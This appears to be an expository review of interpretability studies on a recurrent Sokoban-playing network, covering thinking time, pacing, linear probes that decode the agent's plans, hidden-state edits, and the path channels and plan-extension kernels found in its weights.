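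Taufeeque and colleagues found that six thinking steps let the network solve some levels it had previously failed (6.87% of all levels) but made it fail others it had previously solved (2.23%). The network failed about 23% of levels without thinking steps, so the extra time let it solve a little under a third of those. It solved half of all levels for exactly the same total reward either way. In another 19%, it solved the level both times but earned a higher reward after thinking, and in 5% it earned a lower one.

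Taufeeque and colleagues used a conventional search program to compute the shortest solution to each level. Levels that the network solved only with more thinking steps had longer solutions on average. Thinking also changed the order of the network's moves. In levels that it solved with six thinking steps but failed with none, it placed its first box about four steps too early when it had none.

In one example level, the network without thinking steps first pushes one box a single square to the right. When it then tries to bring a second box to its target, it blocks the way for a third, and the level can no longer be solved. With thinking steps, it moves the second box first, which leaves room for the third.

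In a forum post, Taufeeque and colleagues describe the network as "greedy by default". Discounting in training encourages this, because a box placed on its target now is worth more than the same box placed ten steps later, unless the early push makes the level unsolvable. The forum post reports that the time to place the fourth box barely changes with thinking steps, while their blog post reports that it falls. The discrepancy matters little, because without thinking steps the network never had all four boxes in place in these levels.

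Thinking steps may help the network solve some levels only by preventing a disastrous move in its first few steps, before its hidden state has settled. Taufeeque and colleagues acknowledge this but think it can't be the whole explanation. Even without thinking steps, the first box reached its target after more than six steps on average, so they infer that in many levels the extra time led to a better solution. This inference is rather weak, since the network can make a ruinous push well before any box reaches a target.

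Taufeeque and colleagues measured the benefit of thinking time at different stages of a run of two billion training steps, as the solve rate with eight thinking steps minus the rate with none. Most of the benefit had appeared by 70 million training steps. It grew slightly until about 200 million, then held steady on hard levels and slowly declined on medium ones. The network still improved on medium levels, from 47.9% solved at 100 million training steps to 76.6% at the end, so much of that later improvement must have come from something other than a growing benefit from thinking time. The researchers speculate that the network learned better rules of thumb for when to hurry and when to wait.

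### Pacing

DRC(3,3) sometimes walks in a loop and returns to the same square without touching a box. Taufeeque and colleagues call this pacing. They propose that training favoured it, despite the step penalty and discounting, because it gives the network time to compute before it pushes a box.

Pacing makes sense only in levels where the network would otherwise be quite likely to fail. When the completion bonus is 30 steps away and worth about 4 points, six steps of pacing reduce the return by about 1.3 points in total. If they raised the chance of earning the bonus by only five percentage points, the expected gain would be 0.2 points, far less than the loss.

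The network paces only occasionally. Taufeeque and colleagues recorded 13,702 cycles in the medium validation levels, after merging overlapping ones. If they ran all 50,000 levels in that set, there was about one cycle for every four levels. Most cycles began within the first five steps, when a good plan is most useful. Giving the network six thinking steps at the start of a level removed about 75% of these early cycles.

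In a more precise test, whenever the network was about to walk a cycle of N steps, the researchers made it take N thinking steps on the spot instead. In 82.4% of cases, it then went N steps without starting a cycle. In the blog post, Taufeeque and colleagues write that 82.39% of cycles "disappeared", which is a little too strong, because a cycle could still have started after the N steps they measured.

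For comparison, after the network walked a loop, it made no further loop in the next N steps in 98.8% of cases. Standing still was thus a good but imperfect substitute for walking the loop. Part of the difference may come from the counting, because two laps of the same loop overlap and the researchers would have merged them into one. In at least 60% of levels, the network then took the same path for at least 30 steps whether it had walked the loop or waited.

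This is good evidence that the time matters rather than the walking. It is weaker evidence that the network paces *in order to* gain time. The agent could instead be wandering because its hidden state has not settled yet and no direction stands out. Waiting would then let the state settle, and the wandering would stop, as it did in the experiment.

Taufeeque and colleagues tried to separate these possibilities by adding an action for standing still, which the original agent lacked, and training new networks for 800 million steps. The penalty was 0.1 points for each move and 0.05, 0.07, 0.09 or 0.1 for each step spent standing still, depending on the version. The smaller the penalty for standing still, the more often the agents did it, while the total number of steps spent waiting or walking in loops stayed about the same or fell slightly. The networks solved roughly 60% to 70% of medium levels.

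The researchers conclude that most pacing is deliberate and a small part accidental. An agent that walked in loops only because of poor navigation would have no reason to replace the loops with waiting, so the result counts against that explanation. But training would also favour the option with the smaller penalty in an agent that had no useful move ready and was idling until it found one. The experiment therefore shows that training can change how the agent idles, but not that the agent idles for a purpose.

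Halving the penalty left the total amount of idling about the same, but this is only weak evidence against the idea that the agent idles to gain time, because the penalty is only part of what it loses by idling. If the new networks used the same discounting, each idle step also reduced the value of a bonus 30 steps away by about 0.12 points. Halving the penalty would then have reduced the total loss per idle step by less than a quarter.

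Taufeeque and colleagues also point out that the ResNet almost never walks in loops, which they take to mean that training can remove loops if they do enough harm. But the ResNet has no memory, so when a loop brings it back to the same board, its action probabilities are the same and it may go round again until time runs out. Training therefore penalised loops much more heavily in the ResNet than in DRC(3,3), where a loop lowers the score by about a point.

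Not all pacing is useful thinking. In one hand-built level, a single box stood next to its target and the agent had two equally good routes. The agent walked three steps to the right, came back and took the route on the left. The level did not require this delay, which looks more like indecision. DRC(3,3) also walks in loops until time runs out once a level is lost, so the researchers excluded loops after the last box placement when they analysed the retrained networks.

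### Search or something simpler

Even if the network paces to gain time, it could use that time to search, to extend a single plan step by step, or to apply rules of thumb whose results take a while to spread across the board. A few more steps of computation would help with all three.

A* is a standard search algorithm, and Taufeeque and colleagues used it as a yardstick. It keeps a list of positions it could explore and always continues from the one with the lowest value of

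f = g + h

where g is the number of steps taken to reach the position and h is an estimate of the steps still needed. For h, the researchers took each box's horizontal plus vertical distance to the nearest target and added these up. The number of positions that A* expands before it finds a solution indicates how much searching the level requires, at least for A*. If the network searched in a similar way, it should need more thinking steps on levels where A* expands more positions.

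An early version of the paper reports no correlation between the number of thinking steps the network needs to solve a level and the number of positions A* examines. The revised version reports a weak correlation, which the researchers attribute to the network and A* using different heuristics. This result does not rule out search by the network. The heuristic h used for A* ignores walls and boxes that block one another, so A* may examine many positions that a better-informed search would dismiss at once. A network that searched but recognised hopeless positions could need few thinking steps on those levels.

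The need for thinking time rises with the length of the solution but hardly with the number of positions A* has to expand. This roughly fits a network that builds one route piece by piece, because a longer route takes more pieces, while the number of rejected alternatives makes little difference. The network's design makes this plausible, since nine layers of small filters per environment step may not be enough to work out a long, winding route in one step.

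Taufeeque and colleagues considered a related explanation, that the network uses a heuristic whose reach depends on how far its filters extend. They argued against it because the pool-and-inject connection carries information across the whole board at once, and because the ResNet's filters reach further in each forward pass but it plays worse. They call this evidence weak, which seems right because pool-and-inject conveys no locations and the ResNet differs from DRC(3,3) in too many other ways.

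The levelling-off after six thinking steps is also evidence against a thorough search. A search program that remembers its best plan so far should not get worse when it runs for longer. Guez and colleagues ran an explicit tree search guided by a small DRC network on the hard levels. It solved 94% of them in ten hours, while their best DRC network on its own solved 80% in under 48 minutes. More time can improve results in Sokoban, but DRC(3,3) seems unable to use much more of it. Its planning may be limited, or the test may just be unfamiliar, because training never showed it the same board sixteen times in a row at the start of a level.

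In one level, Taufeeque and colleagues saw the agent put a box on a target, push it off to make room for another box, and then swap them again, indefinitely. Both boxes belonged on the right-hand side of the level, and the agent kept bringing them to the same target. They compare this with a known weakness of planners that handle each subgoal separately. An agent that reliably compared complete plans by their outcomes should have noticed that this plan never ends. However, such cases were rare, and even a good search can miss problems when it looks only a few moves ahead.

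The behaviour of DRC(3,3) shows that it carries useful computation from one step to the next, and that this computation improves decisions whose consequences come much later. A fixed table matching boards to moves could not produce that result, because the board stays the same throughout the thinking steps. On the behaviourist view of Guez and colleagues, this is already a large part of planning. It is not enough to identify a mesa-optimizer, because an agent that compares outcomes, and so has some internal standard for ranking plans, can solve the same puzzles as an agent that extends a single route and may have no such standard.

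Taufeeque and colleagues became more cautious about claiming that the network uses search. An early version of their paper said the evidence "highly suggests" a search algorithm, but granted that multi-step heuristics remained possible. In its conclusion, the revised version claims only that the network represents plans and refines them over time. It bases this claim on plans decoded from the hidden state, which become more accurate during thinking steps.

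## Plans decoded from and edited in the Sokoban network's hidden state

FAR.AI was one of two groups that decoded such plans at about the same time. Thomas Bush of the University of Cambridge led the other study, *Interpreting Emergent Planning in Model-Free Reinforcement Learning*. The two teams shared members, and FAR.AI adapted its main probes from Bush's, so the studies are not fully independent. But the teams trained separate networks and edited plans in quite different levels.

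Bush and colleagues count an agent as planning if it forms sequences of possible future actions, evaluates them by predicting their consequences, and acts on the result. Their procedure has one step for each condition. They first guess which concepts an agent would need to plan in Sokoban, and train linear probes to look for them in the hidden state. Next they decode those concepts at successive moments to see whether the agent develops a plan and revises bad ones. Finally they edit the hidden state and check that the agent's behaviour changes to match.

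Their agent is also a DRC(3,3), but unlike FAR.AI's, it plays on an 8×8 board without the outer wall, and its input encodes what is on each square instead of showing a picture. They trained it for an eighth as many steps as FAR.AI's, and it solves 97.3% of unseen unfiltered levels.

### Two labels for each square

What happens to a Sokoban square after a move depends only on the squares around it. Bush and colleagues therefore guessed that a planning network would represent facts about single squares, and they chose two:

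- The *agent approach direction* is the direction from which the agent will next step onto the square.
- The *box push direction* is the direction in which the agent will next push a box off the square.

Each label has five possible values: up, down, left, right and "never". The last means that the event won't happen again in the episode.

For example, suppose a corridor has squares numbered 1 to 5 from left to right. The agent is on square 2, the last remaining box is on square 3 and its target is square 5. The agent steps right twice, pushing the box to square 4 and then square 5. Before the first step, squares 3 and 4 have the agent label "left", because the agent will enter them from the left. They also have the box label "right". The other squares have "never" for both labels. This includes the target, because the box will stay there. After the first step, square 3 changes to "never"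 for both.

The labels describe what the agent goes on to do, so researchers can assign them only after the episode has ended. A probe that predicts the labels therefore predicts the agent's own behaviour, including its mistakes.

The agent label records where the agent comes from when it enters a square, and the box label records where a box goes when it leaves one. The agent pushes a box by stepping onto the box's square, so both labels describe the same event at the same square. Bush and colleagues also tried the opposite pair, the direction in which the agent leaves a square and the direction in which a box arrives. Single-square probes did moderately worse on this agent label and slightly worse on this box label. Probes that only had to predict *whether* the agent would enter a square, or push a box off it, did only slightly better than the directional ones. The hidden state therefore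 seems to contain the directions as well as the squares that the agent will use.

### Reading the labels with 160 numbers

The smallest probe looks at one square in one layer. It takes the 32 numbers in that layer's cell state after the last tick of a step. For each possible value k of the label, it has 32 weights, w_k, and computes a score

l_k = w_k · g

where g stands for the 32 cell-state numbers, and the dot means multiplying matching entries and adding up the results. The probe predicts the value with the highest score. Five values with 32 weights each make 160 parameters, and the probe uses the same 160 at every square. A larger version sees a 3×3 patch of squares and has 1,440 parameters.

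Bush and colleagues trained the probes on 3,000 episodes (about 106,600 steps) of unfiltered levels and tested them on 1,000 episodes (25,700 steps) of other levels. With 64 squares on the board, the training set contains about 6.8 million examples of each label, which a probe this small can hardly memorize. The one-square version also can't work out a route, because it doesn't see the neighbouring squares, so whatever it predicts about a route must already be present in the 32 numbers it reads.

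Plain accuracy would be a poor measure here. The published precision and recall figures imply that the agent label is "never" on about 80% of squares and the box label on about 90%, so a probe that always predicted "never" would look good. Bush and colleagues instead use the F1 score,

F1 = 2PR / (P + R)

where P, the precision, is the share of the probe's predictions of a value that are correct, and R, the recall, is the share of actual cases that it finds. The macro F1 is the average over the five values. The table shows the macro F1 scores that follow from their results for the separate values.

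| | Layer 1 | Layer 2 | Layer 3 | Raw observation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Agent label, one square** | 0.80 | 0.86 | 0.85 | 0.23 |
| **Agent label, 3×3 patch** | 0.88 | 0.89 | 0.90 | 0.46 |
| **Box label, one square** | 0.87 | 0.93 | 0.87 | 0.25 |
| **Box label, 3×3 patch** | 0.94 | 0.95 | 0.94 | 0.52 |

The last column shows a baseline from probes of the same kind trained on the agent's input instead of its hidden state. If these had done as well, the probes themselves could have been computing the answer. The one-square baseline is very easy to beat because its input is only what is currently on that square, and it never correctly predicted "up", "down" or "left". The 3×3 baseline is a fairer comparison and still does much worse than any probe of the hidden state.

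So the hidden state contains information about the agent's future that a linear probe can't get from the nearby squares. That doesn't show how the network arrived at it, because a network with good rules of thumb about where boxes usually go would also beat this baseline.

### How the plans form

Applying a probe to every square at once gives a map of arrows. In the maps that Bush and colleagues show, the arrows mostly form paths connecting each box to a particular target, and a complete solution often appears very early in the episode. The maps also contain errors, which the network usually corrects in later steps. These errors are more common in the agent's own path than in the box routes, so the researchers suspect that the network mainly plans the box routes and adds the agent's moves where needed.

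The researchers then decoded the maps after every tick. In some levels, a route grows from a box towards a target over several ticks. In others, it grows backwards from a target towards a box, and sometimes the two kinds meet in the middle. Several routes can grow during the same tick. An ordinary search program extends one position at a time, but a convolutional network updates every square together, so growing several routes takes no longer than growing one. Bush and colleagues compare the process to a parallel form of bidirectional search, which works from the start and the goal at once.

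Some routes change after they have formed. In one level, the first map shows a box going down a corridor to the nearest target. This would block the corridor, and the agent could no longer get to the side of the box it needs to push from, or to another box and target. Over the next few ticks, a longer route replaces this one. In another level, the early maps show two boxes going to the same target, although one of the boxes can reach only that target. By the fifth tick, the other box has a route to a different target.

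The researchers also changed levels during play. When they put a wall across a planned route, the network formed a new route around it. When they removed a wall to open a shortcut, the plan changed in three of the five examples they show. Routes formed even on boards without the agent, though some later vanished for reasons Bush and colleagues can't explain.

They built these levels by hand and chose them to illustrate patterns, so the examples can't show how common each pattern is. A test with corridors of different lengths gives better evidence. Each corridor has a target with a box beside it at the mouth, and another box and target at the far end. An agent that immediately pushes the near box onto the near target blocks the corridor and can't solve the level. The corridors were 2, 6, 10 or 14 squares long, with 80 levels of each length. To solve at least half the levels of each length,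 the agent needed zero, one, two and three thinking steps respectively.

Every four extra squares of corridor therefore added about one thinking step (three ticks). In the decoded maps, the planned path grows back from the far end, and the agent's first move changes once the path reaches the corridor's mouth. These results fit well with a plan that grows at a roughly steady rate, and connect the decoded maps to a measurable change in behaviour. But only one path has to grow here, so they don't show that the network compares alternatives.

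Plans also improved on average. Over five thinking steps in 1,000 episodes, the macro F1 for both labels rose from tick to tick. In FAR.AI's network, Taufeeque and colleagues measured plan length by adding up the unbroken chains of predicted moves that start at boxes. Both plan length and F1 increased over the thinking steps.

In hard levels, the F1 score of the box plan was 51.1% when the agent began pacing in a cycle, compared with 68.1% at the same point in episodes where it was not pacing. The score then rose by 0.96 percentage points per step during cycles and 0.60 points otherwise, while the plan grew by 2.03 squares per step during cycles and 1.37 otherwise. Pacing thus tends to happen when the plan is poor, and the plan improves faster during it. However, the comparison matched steps by time but not by plan quality, and a poor plan has more room to improve whether or not the agent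 paces. Another probe, trained to predict whether the agent was in a cycle, reached an F1 score of only 31.0%, compared with 12.8% for always answering yes. Even if the pacing is deliberate, the network doesn't seem to keep a clear record of it.

The two groups disagree about whether this counts as search. The network replaces bad routes, which Bush and colleagues take as a sign that it evaluates its plans. Taufeeque and colleagues saw similar revisions, such as on a level where the probe first predicted that a box would move down and right, then changed its prediction. But they found no sign that the network held several plans at once, and no mechanism for choosing between them.

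They looked for such a mechanism by probing for the critic's estimate of future reward. A probe of a whole layer explained at least 97.7% of the variation in this estimate. The researchers think it probably counts the squares the agent will step on, since the number of steps left almost determines the reward. Probes of single squares explained between 41.0% and 79.2%, and the researchers saw no pattern in them that matched the values of different plans.

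They conclude, with low confidence, that the network does not search. The revised routes don't show whether it does. When two routes lead to the same target, a local rule could weaken one without scoring either plan as a whole, but comparing the two whole plans could produce the same sequence of maps.

### Forcing the agent onto a longer route

To test whether the plans affect behaviour, Bush and colleagues built levels with a short solution and a longer one. In Agent-Shortcut levels, the agent can walk a short or a long path to the area with the boxes and targets. In Box-Shortcut levels, three boxes are already next to targets and the agent can push the fourth along a short or a long route. Without edits, the agent takes the short option. They designed 25 levels of each type and rotated and reflected each to make eight versions, giving 200 levels per type.

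The edit reuses the probe's weights. To make the network represent the value k at a square, the researchers add the probe's weights for k to the cell state there:

g′ = g + w_k

At each step, they added the weights for "never" at every square along the short option. They also added the weights for the appropriate direction at the start of the long option, until the agent or the box had set off that way. They counted an edit as successful if the agent then solved the level by the long option. For comparison, they made the same edits with weights from untrained probes, scaled to a similar size.

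| | Layer 1 | Layer 2 | Layer 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Agent-Shortcut, trained probe** | 94.6% | 90.1% | 98.8% |
| **Agent-Shortcut, random probe** | 33.7% | 29.8% | 27.8% |
| **Box-Shortcut, trained probe** | 56.2% | 72.7% | 80.6% |
| **Box-Shortcut, random probe** | 31.5% | 30.9% | 4.1% |

The random edits worked surprisingly often. Each figure is an average over five random probes. In the Agent-Shortcut levels, the standard deviations were over 30 percentage points, so some random probes must have succeeded much more often than others. Presumably, almost any strong disturbance along the short path can sometimes divert the agent from it. The trained probes still did far better in most cases, with the smallest advantage, about 25 percentage points, for boxes in layer 1.

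The "never" edits could also work by making the network treat the short path as a wall. The agent would then take the long way round, and the researchers would count that as a changed plan. When they used only the directional edits, success rates fell, especially in the Agent-Shortcut levels. Much of the agent's detour therefore came from blocking the short path. For boxes, the directional edits alone produced more of the effect, which is better evidence that the box arrows are part of a plan.

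Another experiment used edits to improve the agent's play on 200 levels like the corridor levels, where the agent has to avoid blocking the entrance. The agent solved most of these levels with thinking time and none without it. Bush and colleagues then gave it no thinking time and instead added one arrow for the agent to enter the corridor, one arrow for it to push the near box aside, or both. With suitable edits, the agent solved levels that it always failed without edits or thinking time. A disturbance that merely confuses the network can make the agent take a detour, but is less likely to make it find a correct solution.

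The edit's success depended on the layer. In layer 2, the arrow for the agent worked very well, while the arrow for the box did no better than random. In layer 3, the box arrow worked much better than the agent arrow. Bush and colleagues suggest that the network detects conflicts between its routes in layer 2, or between layers 2 and 3, and that layer 3 only updates the box routes. This would explain the pattern, but they inferred it from success rates and did not trace the computation.

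To see when the plans emerge in training, they also saved the network every million steps for the first 50 million steps and trained new probes on each saved version. Versions whose plans the probes could decode more accurately also gained more from five thinking steps. This fits the idea that thinking time helps by improving the plan, but it is weaker evidence than the edits because many abilities improve together early in training.

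### A more precise edit for hard levels

Taufeeque and colleagues at FAR.AI object that Bush and colleagues' handmade levels mostly don't require long-term planning. Bush and colleagues used those levels to test the edits, but they tested the probes' predictions on ordinary Boxoban levels, so Taufeeque and colleagues are only partly right to describe the probes as evaluated on toy levels. The FAR.AI team tested both predictions and edits on the hard Boxoban levels.

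Its probes take 192 numbers per square, the h and c values from all three layers. The researchers left out the first five steps of each episode because the plan is still forming then. The F1 scores were 86.4% for box directions and 72.3% for agent directions. These figures are not directly comparable with Bush's, because the levels were harder and FAR.AI pooled the possible values instead of averaging their separate scores. FAR.AI describes its agent label as the direction the agent takes *from* a square. If that wording is exact, Bush's probes predicted this version of the label less accurately, which may account for part of the gap between the agent and box scores.

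The box probe correctly predicted more than 90% of box moves 50 steps before they happened, and most training levels can be solved in fewer than 50 steps. This figure covers only moves that happened, so unlike the F1 score, it doesn't penalise the probe for predicting moves that never happened.

For the edits, FAR.AI developed a more precise method. Adding a probe's weights, as Bush and colleagues did, changes the hidden state by the same amount whatever it already contains. FAR.AI instead looks for the smallest change that raises the probe's score to a chosen level α. If h is the original hidden state and p the probe's weights for the desired direction, the new state is

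h′ = h + p · max(0, α − h·p) / ‖p‖²

Here h·p is the current score and ‖p‖² is the sum of the squared weights. Moving h at right angles to p doesn't affect the score, so the shortest way to raise it is to move along p. Adding t copies of p raises the score by t‖p‖², so reaching α takes (α − h·p)/‖p‖² copies. If the score is already at least α, the max function gives zero and the state doesn't change.

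For a small example, take h = (1, 0), p = (3, 4) and α = 8:

1. The current score is 1×3 + 0×4 = 3, which is 5 short of the target.
2. The squared length of p is 3² + 4² = 25, so the edit adds 5/25 = 0.2 copies of p, or (0.6, 0.8).
3. The new state is h′ = (1.6, 0.8), and its score is 1.6×3 + 0.8×4 = 8.

Adding all of p would have given (4, 4), with a score of 28, moving the state five times as far and well past the target. A change that large can push a network into states that never occurred in training, and its behaviour may then become erratic for reasons unrelated to the plan. Both groups found that overly strong edits work less well.

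FAR.AI's probes have five possible answers, so the researchers also set the scores for the other four to zero. With the best value of α for each probe, the agent acted in line with the edit in 49.3% of cases for box directions and 7.1% for agent directions.

They think the box figure understates the effect, because the network often resists a push that would obviously ruin the level. For example, it avoids pushing a box against a wall if the box would have to come away from the wall later. They therefore also report a best-case figure, for which they tried all three alternative directions at each point and counted a success if at least one worked without an obvious deadlock. The best-case figure was 82.5% for boxes and 20.7% for the agent.

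Having three attempts explains most of that increase. If each attempt independently had a 49.3% chance of success, at least one would succeed in about 87% of cases. The same calculation for the agent gives about 20%. The best-case figures are therefore roughly what one would expect from the averages, and don't by themselves show that the failures were ruinous pushes. The box result is still strong, given that the researchers edited single squares in difficult levels and that some of the alternative pushes may have been impossible from where the agent and boxes stood.

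### Accurate probes with weak effects

The probe for agent directions predicts well, but edits based on it have little effect on behaviour. FAR.AI found the same with two other probes. One predicted which box the agent would move next with an F1 score of 74.2%, but edits based on it worked in only 5.5% of cases. The other predicted which target would be filled next with an F1 score of 54.3%, and edits based on it worked in 4.6% of cases.

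One possible reason is that the information is a by-product of estimating reward. If the critic does this by counting the squares the agent will step on, the network has to mark those squares even if the marks don't influence the agent's next move. A probe would detect the marks, but editing them would mainly change the reward estimate. Taufeeque and colleagues did not test this.

A probe can also read information from a part of the hidden state that the later layers don't use. Suppose two numbers in the hidden state always rise and fall together, but the later layers use only the second. Both predict the behaviour equally well, and the probe is trained only to predict, so it may rely on the first. Editing the first number would then not change the agent's behaviour.

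The network may also undo an edit. In a nearly empty level, FAR.AI's researchers edited the box directions for the first four steps to send a box on a detour. The agent followed the detour for those four steps, then found and took a shorter route when the edits stopped. In most of their experiments, the network returned to a better plan once the editing ended. The researchers suggest that this may be because they edited only one square at a time, while the neighbouring squares still contained the old plan. A weak effect from an edit is therefore poor evidence that the network does not use the edited information.

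Bush's results show a similar mismatch between layers. The one-square probe predicted box directions best in layer 2, with a macro F1 of 0.93, but edits to the box route worked best in layer 3, where the probe scored only 0.87.

Bush and colleagues' edits to the agent's path succeeded in up to 98.8% of cases and FAR.AI's in only 7.1%, but the tests differed. Bush and colleagues edited several squares at every step, in levels designed to have two workable paths, and counted an edit as successful if the agent took the other path. FAR.AI edited one square in a hard level, where the agent often has to get to a particular place behind a box to make the next push, so it can't easily go elsewhere.

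FAR.AI's own simple levels support this explanation. In the level where the agent had wavered between two equally good routes, edits with the agent probe reliably determined which one it took. In more open levels, the box probe guided the agent more effectively. Taufeeque and colleagues conclude that the network prioritizes the box plan and uses the agent directions as secondary guidance. Bush and colleagues drew much the same conclusion from errors in their decoded maps. Later work at FAR.AI traced the plans to individual path channels, and edits to these channels succeeded more often than edits based on probes.

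### Why labels for single squares suit this network

If the cell state at one square indicates that a box will move right from there, a convolutional filter centred on the next square can use this to mark where the box goes next. Because the network uses the same filters everywhere, one probe with 160 parameters can work for every square on the board.

The probe scores support this interpretation. Expanding the input from one square to a 3×3 patch roughly doubled the baseline's macro F1 but added less than 0.1 for probes of the hidden state, so each square's activations already contained most of the information needed for the probes' predictions.

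Bush and colleagues also tested whether the network instead stores its plan as a list of actions, one for each future time step. They trained linear probes with 10,240 parameters on a layer's whole cell state to predict the action one to ten steps ahead. These did only slightly better than probes of the raw input, so the network doesn't seem to store such a list, at least not in a form that a linear probe can read.

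The decoded map shows which way each box will go from each square, but not which box the agent will move first, so it isn't quite a sequence of actions. In Sokoban, the wrong order can lose the level. FAR.AI's definition of a plan allows for this, because its simple model may use a possible future state of the board as well as the current hidden state. Given the positions of the agent and boxes on a future board, the map helps predict what the agent will do there. The order of the pushes must come from somewhere else in the network. The probe for the next box shows that the network has some information about the order, but edits based on that probe hardly changed the order.

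*Interpreting planning in model-free RL*, Bush's summary of the work, argues that this map-like memory is how an agent with no explicit model of its environment could learn to plan. Bush calls the hidden state an implicit model of the environment because it contains enough to represent possible actions and their effects on the boxes, though it doesn't approximate all the rules of Sokoban. He acknowledges that this network is especially well suited to a game played on a grid with local rules, which limits how far the result generalizes. He and his colleagues report preliminary results for a ResNet and another game, Mini PacMan.

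FAR.AI used the layout to run its network on larger boards. The recurrent layers can process a board of any size, but the action head accepts only 10×10 boards. Taufeeque and colleagues replaced the head with probes that predict the next action at each square, and combined their outputs into a single move. On medium validation levels, the combined move matched the original head's choice 77.9% of the time. Without further training of the recurrent layers, the modified network solved 64 of 484 levels with more than ten squares in both dimensions, including one of 13×17.

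That is only 13%, but the levels came from public collections, and many were very different from the training levels. The network solved only 221 of 486 even among those that fitted on the original board. The researchers therefore also built simple levels of increasing size, where the agent has to push boxes through a series of zigzag lanes. The network solved these up to 15×15 squares. From 16×16 onwards, it got the boxes through some of the lanes but never found the complete route, however many thinking steps it had.

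## The planning algorithm read from the Sokoban network's weights

The failure on large zigzag levels also shows a limit of probes. A probe can reveal that a route stops short of its target but not why, because it reads only the result of the network's computation. The weights determine every step of that computation and are the same on every board. Taufeeque and colleagues therefore studied the weights of FAR.AI's DRC(3,3) in *Path Channels and Plan Extension Kernels*, presented at the machine-learning conference ICLR in 2026. They partly explain how the network starts a route, lengthens it, abandons it at an obstacle and chooses among possible routes.

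### Labelling the channels

Each of the three recurrent layers has an output h with 32 channels, for a total of 96, and each channel is a map of the board. Single channels are often hard to interpret because networks tend to mix unrelated features in them. A common remedy is a sparse autoencoder, a second network that learns to rewrite the activations as combinations of a few features from a much larger set. Taufeeque and colleagues tried this for their 2024 paper, but every feature they could interpret was already present in a single channel. The channels also predicted the agent's next move better than the autoencoder's features did, by 5.9% in F1 score on average. These results were a good reason to study the channels directly.

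The researchers inspected all 96 channels and labelled them by hand. A *path channel* marks where a box or the agent will move in a given direction. For example, a high value on a square in a box-right channel means the agent will push a box on that square to the right. Some channels use strongly negative values for the same purpose. Most channels are offset from the board by a square or two, so the researchers tried 25 shifts for each channel and kept the best fit.

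| Group | Channels | What they mark |
|---|---|---|
| **Box movement** | 20 | Squares from which the agent will push a box in a particular direction |
| **Agent movement** | 10 | Squares from which the agent will move in a particular direction |
| **Combined** | 29 | Mixtures of several directions |
| **Next action** | 8 | The agent's next move |
| **Entity** | 8 | Targets, and sometimes boxes or the agent |
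| **Unlabelled** | 21 | Nothing clear |

The box, agent and combined groups make up the 59 path channels. The published list includes the next-action channels in the agent group, but the total is 59 only if those channels are counted separately.

To check the labels, the researchers tried to predict each channel's activations with a linear regression. Its inputs were five facts about the current board, such as where the targets are, and twelve about future moves. For box channels, the predictions had a correlation of 66% with the real activations, compared with 21% when the regression used only the current board. The figures for agent channels were 51% and 13%. The researchers' table lists current-board correlations of 27% for box-right channels and 71% for entity channels, although they write that these correlations were below 20% for all channels. The gap between the two regressions still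 supports the labels for the path channels.

The same check gave 40% and 16% for the unlabelled channels, so they also seem to contain information about future moves. Some may be part of the planning mechanism in a way nobody has yet recognised.

Some path channels cover roughly the next ten steps, while others cover moves about 10 to 50 steps ahead. The researchers marked eight of the box and agent channels as long-term. The network can use both kinds when a plan needs the same square twice. Suppose the agent will soon push a box right from a certain square, and will later push a box down from there:

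1. At first, the short-term right channel and the long-term down channel are both active at that square.
2. The short-term right channel sends a strong negative signal to the short-term down channel. This keeps it inactive, although the long-term channel is already sending it a positive signal.
3. The agent pushes the box right. The next image shows the agent and the box in new positions, and filters that detect them cancel the completed move.
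4. The negative signal stops, and the down move appears in the short-term channel.

### Testing the labels

Most of what the network needs to remember passes through the LSTM's output h, although the cell state c is nominally the memory, so the researchers concentrated on h's channels. Replacing c with its average value at the start of every step reduced the solve rate by only 21%, while doing the same to h left the network unable to solve any levels.

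The researchers then removed the memory from selected groups of channels. They call the method a single-step cache, which suggests that the channels kept only what the network had computed in the latest step. On medium levels, the solve rate fell by 57.6% when they did this to the 59 path channels and by 10.5% when they did it to the other 37. Disabling more channels might do more damage regardless of what they contain, so the researchers also tested 37 path channels chosen at random. The solve rate then fell by 41.3%, about four times the drop for the 37 other channels.

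The other 37 channels still matter. One of them responds to targets and boxes, and the researchers note that ablating it changed 18 of 20 levels. The network can work out where the targets are from each new image, so it loses little when such a channel's memory of earlier steps is lost, but it takes much longer to rebuild a half-finished route.

The researchers also edited channels to change what the agent did. The table compares these edits with the earlier ones based on probes.

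| What the researchers edited | Success rate |
|---|---|
| **Pooled next-action channels** | 99.7% |
| **Grid next-action channels** | 98.9% |
| **Box and agent channels together** | 88.1% |
| **Box channels** | 86.3% |
| **Agent channels** | 53.2% |
| **Box directions, through a probe** | 82.5% |
| **Agent directions, through a probe** | 20.7% |

Taufeeque and colleagues conclude that editing channels works better than editing through probes. The difference is clear for the agent's moves, but for boxes it is small and the margins of error overlap. The probe figures are the best-case ones from the 2024 paper, where the averages were only 49.3% for boxes and 7.1% for the agent. If the channel figures are averages, channels have a much larger advantage than the table shows.

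The next-action channels score almost 100% because they are the last stage before the agent's move. The network first copies the box route into the agent channels, shifted by one square because the agent must stand behind the box. The agent channels also compute the agent's path to the box. Four "grid" channels, one for each direction, then pick out the move at the agent's current square. The network takes the maximum of each grid channel over the board and spreads it across a "pooled" channel, which the action head reads. This discards the location, but the action head needs only the direction.

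### How a route starts and grows

The network starts its routes from the image. The encoder's two layers contain no nonlinear operations, so researchers can combine their filters with those of a recurrent layer into a single 9×9 filter that acts directly on the image. Taufeeque and colleagues found that many of the combined filters for the box channels detect a box or target a few squares away. In a box-right channel, they activate squares just to the right of a box and just to the left of a target, so the network begins with one piece of route leaving the box and another arriving at the target.

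The researchers call the filters that connect these pieces *plan extension kernels*. Linear extension kernels lengthen a route by one square in the same direction, working forwards from boxes and backwards from targets.

Suppose a corridor has squares numbered from left to right, with a box on square 2 and a target on square 8. The finished plan in the box-right channel should mark squares 2 to 7, since a push from square 7 puts the box on the target. If the encoder marks squares 2, 3 and 7, the forward kernel adds square 4 and the backward kernel adds square 6. On the next pass, both add square 5, completing the route.

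Turn extension kernels copy activation from one direction's channel to another's, so a route that has been going right can continue down. Their weights are smaller than those of the linear kernels, so a route normally goes straight until something stops it, and only then turns.

Each kernel extends a route by only one square, but the network has several channels for each direction, spread over its layers, so a route can grow by several squares in one environment step. On a 20×20 level, the pieces of the route extended 7 to 10 squares from the box and the target within the first four steps. This offers a mechanism for how plans grow from both ends, as Bush and colleagues had seen in the maps they decoded in *Interpreting Emergent Planning in Model-Free Reinforcement Learning*.

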